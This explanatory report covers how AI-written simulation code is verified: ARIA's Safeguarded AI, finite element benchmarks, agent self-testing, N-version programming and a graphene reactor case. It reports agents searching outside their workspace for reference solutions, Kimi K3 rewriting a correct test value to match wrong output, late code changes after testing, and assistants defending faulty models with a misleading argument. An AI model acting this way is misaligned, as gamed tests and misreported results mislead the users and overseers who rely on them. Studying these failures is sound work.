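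Properties can be tested before anyone relies on them, as Kim and colleagues did with the rules used to judge their simulated machines. They ran 72 alternative correct programs, which the rules should accept, and 542 deliberately faulty ones, each of which should break a particular rule. Every program got the expected verdict. Four practitioners also reviewed the 100 task descriptions, which led to revisions in 18. A single correct program would have been enough to expose the error in the gripper property. A correct program opens the gripper before X22 comes on, so the model checker would have reported a violation, and anyone who investigated would have found that the property was wrong. But the program would have to come from someone who had read the sensor's description properly.

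### Proof as a condition for using AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of verification to powerful AI systems in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing cannot give enough confidence in such systems, because testers may miss serious faults. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

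"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes accepting an AI system, or its individual outputs, only with a quantitative guarantee. This needs three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Using the world model, a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification, or at least gives a reliable bound on the probability of harm. In S2C, these correspond roughly to the plant's equations, the numerical targets and the check of the inequalities. Verification doesn't require understanding how the AI works inside, just as checking the inequalities doesn't require knowing how a solver found P.

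Andrew Dickson and other critics object that such a proof is about a mathematical description, so the remaining risk is that the world model or the specification is wrong. The pendulum and the gripper are small examples of these two problems. A world model that includes people, markets or ecosystems would be much harder to get right than a model of a pendulum, and nobody could test it with an experiment as simple as releasing the pendulum.

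Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could write much of the world model, but the evidence on this is mixed. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira had agents build 108 simulation models of factories, of which 93 were valid. The other 15 ran normally but gave wrong answers, and only comparison with trusted reference models caught all of them. A new situation may have no reference model, and a model can fit the available data even when its physics is wrong. Human experts make such errors too, and in the same study the agents' models exposed a mistake in a published model of a welding workshop.

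*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains several replies to the objection. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, as the range of gravity terms did for the pendulum. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan that it proves safe for n steps will actually be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee accounts for errors in the model, but it can be weak. If ε is one in 1,000, the guarantee falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. A 99% guarantee over the same number of steps would need ε to be about one in 100,000, and someone would have to justify that number.

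Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't necessarily follow, because an AI might succeed by correcting its course as it goes, without accurate long-range predictions. Even if it had an accurate model, people might not be able to extract and check it.

Dalrymple and colleagues' best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. An engineer can read the −2 in the pendulum's equation and check whether the pendulum is hanging or upright, though someone has to think to do so. The assumptions behind a set of tests are often not written down at all. The proposal is also much easier to apply to narrow specifications. They mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain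 pathogens, a requirement that can be written without defining harm in general.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on the proposal. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched and Nora Ammann now directs. The programme originally aimed to build what ARIA called a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped the machine-learning part because he expected many of the same capabilities to appear soon anyway.

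Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million intended for that part into software tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and largely accepts the critics' point about where the risk goes: "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme therefore develops ways for people to audit specifications, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

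ARIA has also dropped a planned funding call for computer-controlled physical systems and now concentrates on cybersecurity, citing the speed of AI progress and the urgency of the threat. The change makes the modelling problem smaller, because the definition of a programming language already specifies most of what a program can do. Existing projects on physical systems will continue to their scheduled end.

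## Finite element code tested by the agent that wrote it

The gripper program passed its model check because GPT-5.5 had misread a sensor and then written the same misreading into the properties the program was checked against. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) looked for such failures on a larger scale, in agents that write finite element code and test it themselves. They set 17 tasks and gave 15 models five attempts at each. In a separate track, the same models wrote tests for this kind of code. Six of the models also worked as agents that could run and revise their programs before submitting them.

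Each task states its governing equations, so the models could not choose the wrong ones, though choosing wrongly is a serious danger in a full simulation. The models still had to turn the equations into a program that gives the right numbers.

### A bar that remembers its past

One task asks for a function that calculates the stress in a metal bar as it stretches and shrinks. Suppose the bar has a stiffness of 200 gigapascals and starts to yield at 250 megapascals. Stretching it by 0.2% would produce 400 megapascals if it stayed elastic. Above 250, though, part of the stretch becomes permanent. Permanent stretching also strengthens the metal, which engineers call hardening. Let p be the permanent strain, and let the yield stress rise by H·p, with H = 50 gigapascals (far too high for ordinary steel, but it gives round numbers). The stress σ, in megapascals, must then satisfy two equations:

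σ = 200,000·(0.002 − p) and σ = 250 + 50,000·p

The solution is p = 0.0006 and σ = 280.

The function must store p because the bar's next response depends on it. In isotropic hardening, the bar now yields at 280 megapascals in both tension and compression. In kinematic hardening, the subject of another task, the elastic range shifts but stays 500 megapascals wide, so the bar yields in compression at only 220. Other tasks deal with bending plates, bonded surfaces that gradually separate, and vibrating solid bodies. The largest tasks need 13 supporting functions, and some versions of these tasks supply none of them.

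To grade a test, Hamdi and colleagues run it on a correct program and on programs with known faults. The test succeeds only if it accepts the correct program and rejects every faulty one assigned to it. For example, a faulty program might use kinematic hardening where the task calls for isotropic hardening. A test that only stretches the bar by 0.2% would miss this fault, because both programs return 280. If the test then compresses the bar to a strain of −0.06%, it can distinguish them, because the correct program returns −240 and the faulty one −224. A test that expected 290 after the first stretch would also count as a failure, because it would reject the correct program.

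### Good coders and good testers

In the first part of the study, the models wrote each answer in one go, without running anything.

| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 36.5% |

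Fable wrote the best programs but only middling tests, while Luna, which wrote much weaker programs, ranked third of the 15 models for its tests. The tasks varied widely in difficulty. Fourteen models solved one of the meshing tasks every time, but the models failed in 71 of 75 attempts at the formulas for the Specht element, a triangular plate element.

*FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same research group, used easier tasks from a first graduate course. The best model at programming, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 30 of 33 tasks at least once in five attempts and 26 in all five. The best at testing, GPT-5, scored 73.8%. The new scores are not much higher, but the tasks are harder, so a direct comparison would be unfair to the newer models.

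The test scores don't measure whether the models can decide what to test, because the models received a name and description for each test they had to write. Fable also got 0% on one version of the vibrating-solids task and 100% on another, although both versions require the same function. Its average of 49.9% may depend heavily on which tests it was asked to write.

### One success in three, or three out of three

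A model that solves a task in three of five runs has a success rate of 60%. Hamdi and colleagues also report two figures based on every possible group of three runs, and five runs give ten such groups. Since only two runs failed, every group includes at least one success, so the estimated chance of at least one success in three runs is 100%. Only one group contains three successes, so the estimated chance of succeeding in all three runs is 10%.

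In general, with c successes in n runs, the two estimates are

1 − C(n − c, 3)/C(n, 3) and C(c, 3)/C(n, 3)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the example, they give 1 − 0/10 and 1/10.

The 100% is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct program among the three. An engineer who can't tell right from wrong output will probably use the first program that runs, which is correct 60% of the time. If a project relies on the model's work three times and needs it to be correct each time, the relevant figure is 10%. These estimates are crude because, with five runs, a task's three-out-of-three score can only be 0%, 10%, 40% or 100%. Averaging over 17 tasks smooths them somewhat.

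| Model and set-up | At least one success in three | Three out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, without running code | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, without running code | 93.5% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, without running code | 90.6% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 in SimpleAgent | 96.5% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenHands | 91.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, without running code | 70.6% | 38.8% |
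| GPT-5.6 Luna in SimpleAgent | 80.6% | 38.2% |

SimpleAgent is a minimal program written for the study, in which an agent can only run Python or submit. OpenHands is a general coding framework with file editing, a command line and a web browser. Opus 5 improved in both. Luna found a correct program more often in SimpleAgent but was no more consistent. No single agent was as consistent as Fable, which never ran its code. Fable did not take part in the single-agent trials, where it might have done even better.

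Tools could also make performance worse. Kimi K3 solved one task in all five runs without tools, but with OpenHands it used up its budget in all five runs and submitted nothing. In preliminary runs, some OpenHands agents searched outside their workspace for the reference solutions, so Hamdi and colleagues isolated the agents from those files. The agents still had internet access, and some downloaded material from the public FEM-Bench repository, which contained the earlier study's tasks.

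### Six failures of self-checking

The six models made 1,020 runs as agents and submitted a program in 926 of them. Of these programs, 249 (27%) were wrong, and all 249 runs had included some kind of check. To find out what had gone wrong, Hamdi and colleagues read more than 20 of the logs, drew up six categories and had three language models label each run. A fourth model settled the 145 cases where they disagreed. A run can belong to several categories.

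| What went wrong with the check | Share of the 249 runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests covered too few cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a cube aligned with the axes. The program failed on a distorted mesh. |
| The checks were too general | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took a symmetric stiffness matrix and correct rigid motion as confirmation of its formulas. Its program also failed on a distorted mesh. |
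| The tests shared an error with the code | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in the isotropic bar task and used the same misreading to calculate the expected stresses. |
| The agent adjusted the test to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress in the kinematic bar task with a calculation that matched its wrong output. |
| The agent changed the code after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna revised a bar program after its last test. The accumulated permanent strain came out negative, which is impossible. |
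| The tests were too lenient | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the displacement it was testing, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. |

A cube is a poor test because a program with real mistakes can pass it. To calculate strains, the program uses a small matrix that describes how each element stretches and skews. A cube aligned with the axes has no skew, so this matrix is diagonal, and swapping its rows and columns changes nothing. A program that swaps them by mistake passes on the cube but fails on a distorted element. Checking that the stiffness matrix is symmetric wouldn't catch the mistake, because that matrix is symmetric by construction, even when the strains used to build it are wrong.

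The shares in the table describe how faulty programs got through their agents' tests, but they don't measure how likely a program with thin tests is to be wrong. Hamdi and colleagues labelled only the failed runs, and successful agents may have written equally thin tests and been lucky. If a program passes its own tests and then fails the benchmark, there is, almost by definition, some test that the agent should have written and didn't.

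Fourteen of the 15 cases of late changes came from SimpleAgent, which accepted a submission if the agent's latest run had finished without an error. It didn't check that the submitted code was the code in that run. Comparing the two files would have prevented those 14 cases.

### When the test repeats the mistake

A reviewer who reads the log can notice most of these failures, for example that no test used a distorted mesh, that the permitted error is enormous or that the agent edited the program after the last test. The reviewer could still miss a test that makes the same mistake as the code, because it looks like a good test.

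In the bar task, for example, an agent might take H to be the slope of the stress curve after yielding. The two are easy to confuse because both describe hardening and have units of stress. Yielding starts at a strain of 0.00125, so the agent calculates 250 + 50,000·(0.002 − 0.00125) = 287.5 megapascals instead of the correct 280. It writes this formula into the program and uses it again to work out the expected value for the test, so the two values agree exactly. The log shows a specific number, a tight tolerance and a pass. Tests at other strains would also pass if their expected values came from the same formula, and the existing test would reject a correct program. The reviewer has to check the definition of H in the specification to find the error.

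The order in which a model writes code and tests also matters. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five language models had written for ordinary programming problems, choosing ones that passed at least half of the existing tests. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Konstantinou and colleagues point out that a language model continues all the text before it, so the faulty code influences the tests much as the instructions do.

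*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) also found that models write more misguided tests, which confirm a fault, when they can see the faulty code. Only 2.98% of their tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the repaired one, as a useful test would. Models trained to reason at length tended to write more misguided tests than other models.

Writing the tests first is therefore worthwhile and takes no extra work, but tests written this way still missed three quarters of the faults in Konstantinou and colleagues' study. If a model misunderstands H when it reads the specification, it will probably do so whether it writes the tests or the code first.

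### A separate coder and tester

Hamdi and colleagues divided the work between two agents, a coder and a tester. The coder writes the program. The tester reads the same specification but not the coder's conversation or source code, and receives the program only in compiled form. The tester writes tests, keeps them for later versions, and sends the coder comments with the names of the failed tests. Only the tester can submit the program, so the coder cannot change it after approval.

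With Astra as the coder and Fable as the tester, the chance of at least one success in three attempts was 97.6%, and the chance of three successes was 88.8%. These were the highest scores in the study. With the roles reversed, the chances were 91.8% and 84.7%.

In one run, Astra's tests found errors that a benchmark had missed in Fable's program for calculating how a rubber-like sheet deforms. The first version matched a known solution for uniform stretching to within about 10⁻¹¹, but it failed seven of Astra's 15 tests, which used other loads and meshes. Fable corrected one calculation, and four tests still failed. Astra then moved every point on the boundary sideways by the same amount. Every point inside should have moved with it, but an interior node ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative and fixed it, and the third version passed all 27 tests as well as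 the benchmark.

Hamdi and colleagues call the two-agent set-up exploratory, and the comparison is incomplete because they never ran Fable or Astra as a single agent. The only baselines are the scores without running code, 79.4% and 68.8% for three out of three, so the improvement to 88.8% could come from the second agent or from being able to run the program. They also designed the set-up after studying failures on the same 17 tasks. They suggest comparing it with single agents that have the same computing budget. The 85 runs with Astra as the coder cost $65.72, against $38.54 for Opus 5 on its own in SimpleAgent.

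Programs were correct slightly more often when Fable did the testing (79 out of 85, against 75 when Astra did), even though Fable scored only 49.9% in the test-writing track and Astra scored 82.6%. The difference of four programs is small enough to be luck, but the test-writing score evidently isn't a reliable guide to choosing the tester.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

An engineer without a good test could ask for three programs and accept the answer that at least two of them give. In the earlier example of three correct runs out of five, seven of the ten possible groups of three contain at least two correct programs. The other three contain one correct program and two wrong ones. If the two wrong programs give different answers, there is no majority and the engineer knows that something is wrong, but if they give the same wrong answer, the engineer accepts it.

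Software engineers call this method N-version programming, and its benefit depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides whether radar echoes justify launching an interceptor missile. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

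Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the 1,000,000 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives an expected number of about 127 if the failures had been independent. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on 936. By chance alone, both would be expected to fail on about 0.3 inputs (323 × 936 / 1,000,000), but version 20 failed on all 323 inputs where version 8 did.

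Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with rounded numbers. Others, checking whether three points lie on a line, remembered that the angle between them can be 0 degrees but forgot that it can also be 180. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same parts. They didn't blame the specification, since they had already cleaned it up after an earlier experiment.

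Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. The two had originally concluded only that the failures were not independent for this problem, and that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using the same specification, five coding agents running 23 models, and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. The other 21 had 429 coincident failures, where 115 would be expected if they failed independently. More than half of the pairs of failing programs from different coding agents failed on exactly the same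 inputs.

The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The specification requires programs to check whether the points fit inside a circle of a given radius. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 is enough to contain them. With a permitted radius of 6, these programs return no when the correct answer is yes.

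Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of this drop came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. Without that program, the average for single programs would be about 173, and the benefit of voting would look much smaller.

### Language models that fail together

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. Failures coincided most on extreme inputs,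 such as the largest permitted value, where people most want a second opinion. Most of the 12 models were small or fairly old, so the exact percentages may not apply to Fable or Astra.

It is unclear whether better models make more independent mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less like other models' failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite on general test questions, where more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Choosing models from different companies is therefore sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that their mistakes will be independent.

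It would be better to measure how much the models' errors overlap. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calculates how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one is wrong. Someone choosing one model to write the code and another to test it could calculate this share on old problems with known solutions.

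Astra and Fable come from different companies, but together they still approved 16 wrong programs in 170 runs. Eight of those were for the Specht element, on which the pair succeeded only twice in ten attempts. Hamdi and colleagues did not analyse these approvals, so the testers may have shared the coders' misreadings or written tests that missed the faults. In either case, expected values that neither model produced would help. They could come from a published solution, as long as someone copies them from the publication instead of asking a model to recall them.

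## A reactor simulation that converged on the wrong physics

Hamdi and colleagues gave their models the governing equations. In a full simulation, the AI often has to choose the equations too, and the user may not be able to judge the choice. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) documents such a case. The lead researcher had studied electrical engineering and knew some Python and C, but had no training in fluid mechanics or heat transfer. In April and May 2026, the researcher simulated a reactor for growing graphene, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (later 5.5) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as coding assistants.

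Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, can be grown by passing methane over hot copper foil, where the methane breaks down and leaves carbon on the surface. The simulated reactor is a tube 60 cm long and 2.54 cm across. The gas in it is mostly argon and hydrogen, with about 0.5% methane, at roughly a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. It enters at 300 K, about room temperature, and passes through a section heated to 1,273 K. The simulation used MOOSE, an open-source finite element program that builds its equations from modules, roughly one per term.

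The researcher tried three ways of prompting. The first was a single request for the complete simulation. Neither assistant produced one that converged, meaning the solver never settled on an answer. The second built the model in six stages, each with a check fixed before the stage began. The third used the same stages and checks but added four instructions taken from published research.

| Stage | What it adds | Check |
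|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature | 300 K at both ends, 1,273 K in the heated section |
| 2 | Methane | No loss of methane anywhere without a reaction |
| 3 | Gas flow | Speed at the centre is twice the inlet speed, within 1% |
| 4 | Effect of heat on the flow | Gas speeds up in line with its fall in density |
| 5 | Methane carried by the expanding gas | Mass conserved within 1%, no loss of methane without a reaction |
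| 6 | Reaction on the copper | Coverage between 0 and 1, methane balance within 0.3%, Stage 5 result returns when the reaction is off |

Chiang and He required more than convergence before moving to the next stage, and they did not accept an assistant's explanation as evidence. They wanted to catch each error in the stage where it arose, while they had only one new piece of physics to suspect.

### An inlet speed four times too high

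In Stage 3, GPT set the speed of the gas at the inlet to 14.6 m/s. The correct value is 3.45 m/s, which a reader can calculate by hand. The reactor receives 100.5 standard cubic centimetres of gas per minute, measured as the volume it would fill at atmospheric pressure and, by a common convention, 0 °C. This is 1.675 × 10⁻⁶ cubic metres per second. The pressure in the tube is 106.6 pascals, so the gas expands by a factor of 101,325/106.6, or about 950. Warming it from 273 to 300 K expands it by a further factor of 1.10, for a total flow of 1.75 × 10⁻³ cubic metres per second. Dividing this flow by the tube's cross-section, π × 0.0127² or 5.07 × 10⁻⁴ square metres, gives 3.45 m/s.

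The same calculation with the furnace temperature of 1,273 K gives 14.6 m/s, so GPT may have used that temperature for gas that enters at room temperature. This is an inference from the numbers, since Chiang and He report no cause. If it is right, the simulation expanded the gas a second time as it warmed, raising its average speed in the heated section to about 62 m/s.

The checks in Stages 3 to 5 could not catch this error because none of them depends on the absolute speed. A centre speed of 29.2 m/s is twice 14.6, just as 6.9 is twice 3.45. Stage 4 also checks a ratio, comparing the rise in speed with the fall in density, and mass conservation requires only that as much gas leaves as enters. The wrong value went unnoticed for 13 prompts, until Stage 6. Chiang and He call this kind of failure "silent drift".

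The Stage 3 check is also faulty. Its factor of two is correct for a round tube, but the finished models are flat cross-sections, and the factor for a flat channel is 1.5. A correct model would therefore fail the check as written.

### Methane that disappeared without reacting

Gas that warms from 300 to 1,273 K at constant pressure expands to 4.2 times its original volume. Its density ρ falls by that factor and its speed u rises by the same factor, so the mass flow ρ·u stays constant along the tube. The methane flow is ρ·u·Y, where Y is methane's share of the gas by mass. Without a reaction, the methane flow must also stay constant, so Y cannot change.

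Without the literature, both assistants chose a MOOSE module that omits the density, which in effect keeps u·Y constant. If we ignore diffusion, Y, the methane's share of the gas, must then fall by a factor of 4.2, or 76%, as the gas speeds up in the heated section. A newcomer would have no reason to be suspicious, because the copper in the heated section should consume methane.

Chiang and He report a false loss of about 73%, close to this estimate, but they give conflicting explanations for it. In the appendix, they attribute it to the missing density. In the main text, they attribute it to a version that had effectively lost its flow term, and they report a dip of only 0.7% for the version that kept the term. Either the loss or the dip could be mistaken for real chemistry.

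Switching off the reaction exposes the error, because methane should then stay constant and any change must be spurious. Chiang and He recommend this test at every stage that involves methane, and would reject a model if the inlet and outlet values differ by more than 0.01%. Checking the whole tube, as they do in Stage 2, would be safer because comparing only the two ends could miss the error. The gas cools again before it leaves, so in the simple estimate, which assumes constant pressure, Y returns to its original value at the outlet.

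The test also has to be repeated at later stages, because GPT's first Stage 6 model no longer included the term for methane carried by the flow, which Stage 5 was supposed to have settled. The repair was harder because the module had no setting for density. GPT tried to supply the density anyway, then wrote a wrapper that still called the same module. The false difference between inlet and outlet fell below 0.01% only after a rebuild that conserved ρ·Y. MOOSE's open code helped because the researcher could look up which equation each module computes.

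### A surface that filled in half a second

The second main failure happened with the literature instructions in place. If θ is the fraction of the copper that graphene covers, the corrected model has the form

dθ/dt = R_dep·(1 − θ) − R_etch·θ

The first term describes carbon settling on bare copper, which slows as the surface fills, and the second describes hydrogen etching carbon away. R_dep is 19 times R_etch, so the two terms balance at θ = 19/20, or 95% coverage.

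Claude's first version omitted the factor (1 − θ) and the etching. In the second version, the condition meant to remove methane at the surface had no effect, the surface calculation used a fixed methane concentration instead of the local one, and the units were inconsistent. For example, the molar mass of carbon was 12 kilograms per mole instead of 12 grams. The third version used an inverted formula for the gas density, and the surface was 98.5% covered after half a second.

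Claude defended all three versions by arguing that the reactor has a low Damköhler number. This number compares how fast a reaction runs with how fast gas brings in new material. When it is low, the reaction barely changes the methane concentration, which is also true of the corrected model. But the number can't be used to work out how long the surface should take to fill. When the researcher questioned the third version, Claude elaborated the argument and then reframed it, but didn't find the fault. GPT used the same argument to defend two models that deposited almost no carbon.

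The faulty third version kept θ between 0 and 1 and balanced the methane almost perfectly, as the Stage 6 check required. Two simple comparisons would have caught the error. First, 98.5% is more than the corrected model can reach. The second comparison uses the time needed to fill the surface, roughly the amount of carbon in a full layer divided by the deposition rate. The published values give 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ divided by 7.1 × 10⁻⁸, or about 880 seconds.

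Chiang and He estimated the acceleration at about 200 times, based on an expected time on the order of 100 seconds. Their own rates imply between 900 and 1,700 seconds, so the true factor was probably well over 1,000. A manual audit of the equations finally found the faults. They now recommend calculating the filling time before accepting any result from this stage.

### What the literature changed

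The four instructions reduced the number of prompts at Stage 6 from 23 to 2 for GPT and from 11 to 4 for Claude. Over all six stages, the number fell from 36 to 9 for GPT and from 16 to 10 for Claude. Chiang and He found that the assistants applied published facts more reliably when the prompt stated them as instructions. For example, Claude left out hydrogen etching when it appeared only in a summary of the literature.

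One of the instructions gave the correct form of the methane equation, so it is unsurprising that it saved prompts. A run with fewer prompts can still produce a wrong model, as the coverage failure shows. The researcher, who also classified the failures, may have learned from one run to the next, and GPT changed version partway through the run without literature. With one operator and one reactor, the percentages can't be used to predict how many prompts another newcomer would save.

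The finished models are better verified than validated. Nobody fitted their reaction rates to measured growth in this reactor. GPT's first deposition rate was about 53 times too low to produce visible growth, and the researcher raised it to a plausible value. Chiang and He therefore describe the results as illustrative, not as predictions of how fast graphene will grow.

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with the same simulator, MOOSE. The researchers gave language models 220 problems and let them repair their input files using only the run-time messages. After the repairs, 39–40% of all cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash ran but encoded the wrong physics. A simulation could count as having run even if it started solving and failed later.

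Because MOOSE's modules correspond to known terms, Song and colleagues could write a program that reconstructs the equations from an input file and compares them with the intended ones. When the models received a list of the differences, the share of runnable but wrong cases fell to 28–31%. The comparison can reveal a missing term, but it would not flag an inlet speed of 14.6 m/s if the description of the intended physics contained the same number. Outside the benchmark, a language model writes that description.

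Many simulation agents have had no such check. *CFD Forge* (2026) reports that most of the fluid-dynamics agents it reviews count a run without errors as a success. Experts who read the logs for *SimulCost* (2026) also found models wrongly treating convergence as the only criterion for success. Automated mathematical checks can help a lot with numerical faults. In *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026), they reduced silent failures from 42% to 1.5% across 134 test cases. But those checks test whether a problem is well posed and its solution accurate, so an agent can pass them while solving the wrong problem.

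### Checks built into the workflow

Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, describe a system that runs its checks automatically. It prepares simulations of carbon dioxide stored underground for GEOS, an open-source simulator of flow and deformation in rock. They designed it around four failures of language models:

- The model writes input that the simulator can't accept.
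- It combines valid parts into a setup that is physically inconsistent or differs from the request.
- It damages a working part of the input while repairing another.
- It leaves an error that a completed simulation does not reveal.

The third failure occurred during development. A fix meant to remove some warnings also removed the event that drove the solver, so the simulator exited without taking a single time step.

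In their system, the language model interprets the request and the simulator's error messages, and writes only the parts of the input that no fixed rule covers. Ordinary code calculates the initial pressures and well settings, and checks the input and the results. When a user supplies an existing input file, the model may propose only small, specific edits to it. The system accepts a simulation if it finishes, passes every applicable physics check and matches the request. It does not accept a simulation if the data for a required check are missing.

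Taverniers and colleagues tested four configurations on two flow problems, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model and 20 attempts each. Each row of the table adds one component to the row above.

| Configuration | Input in a valid format | Simulation accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With documentation, examples and instructions | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With automatic corrections to the input's structure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
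| With initial conditions and controls calculated by rule | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With the documentation, the model wrote valid files but still got the physical setup wrong every time. Taverniers and colleagues succeeded by taking the setup away from the model. They used the same two problems while developing the rules, so the last row is weak evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar request. The repair tests have the same weakness. The system fixed all three defects they planted, each with one edit, but they had chosen defects that it had a known way to repair.

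One failure during development resembled the inlet speed error. The request was to inject 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days and then only monitor the site until day 3,650. The generated files set the rate to 5 or 10 kg per second and did not stop injection on day 1,460. At 10 kg per second for the whole period, the site would receive about 3.2 million tonnes instead of 0.25 million. The mass balance check still passed, because the increase in stored gas matched the amount injected in the simulation. The system now compares the injection rate and dates with those in the request.

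In another test, Taverniers and colleagues planted seven errors and switched off the input checks. Five of the faulty simulations crashed or failed the physics check, and two passed. One of those two had a negative density for the solid rock. In the other, the caprock, which should seal the gas in, was as permeable as the storage rock beneath it. This simulation's output matched the correct one's over the period simulated, so no check on the results could have found the error. Anyone comparing each layer's permeability with the request would easily see it, but one of the system's own checks is too loose to catch it. That check passes if any permeability in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested value, whichever layer it belongs to.

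They also tested a second language model call as a critic on 12 faulty inputs and their 12 correct counterparts. It identified all 12 errors, but it approved only one of the correct inputs unchanged and sent the other 11 to a person. Someone who gets that many false alarms may well stop reading them. The critic did not meet the standard they had set in advance, and they left it out of the main tests.

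### Benign, loud and silent errors

*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by their effect on the result. Atomistic simulations calculate how individual atoms move over very short time steps. If the user asks for steps of 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), using 1 femtosecond instead is a benign error, which wastes time but leaves the result valid. Using 10 is a loud error, because the simulation crashes. Using 3 is a silent error, because the simulation finishes but its physics is wrong.

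Paimon has a coordinating agent and several specialists, each of which handles one software package. Its developers tested it on how fast lithium ions diffuse through battery electrolytes, which is calculated from the average squared distance the ions travel. In an earlier test of one specialist on its own, 99 of 100 scripts failed, all because of the same wrongly chosen option. It subtracted the average motion of the lithium ions instead of that of the whole liquid. If two ions move 3 and 1 units in the same direction, their mean squared distance is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. After subtracting their average of 2, it is only 1. With ten ions moving independently, the option would lower the result by about 10% on average, which is too small to notice by looking at the result. When a stronger model marked the relevant parts of the manual, the success rate rose from 1% to 66%.

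Park and colleagues then ran the complete workflow 30 times with Paimon and 30 times with a single agent that had the same tools and instructions.

| | No errors | Benign only | Loud | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon | 22 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Single agent | 17 (including any benign errors) | – | 1 | 12 |

Paimon's advantage came partly from requiring each specialist to describe its data for the next one, and partly from critics that review each step. Park and colleagues caution that they did not try to optimize the single agent. The comparison also covers only one kind of calculation.

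In four of Paimon's runs, the data fell slightly short of the required quality and the agent did not extend the simulation. In three of them it told the user about the shortfall and recommended a longer run, so Park and colleagues counted the error as benign. They counted the fourth as silent because the agent reported the number without a warning.

### What a non-expert can approve

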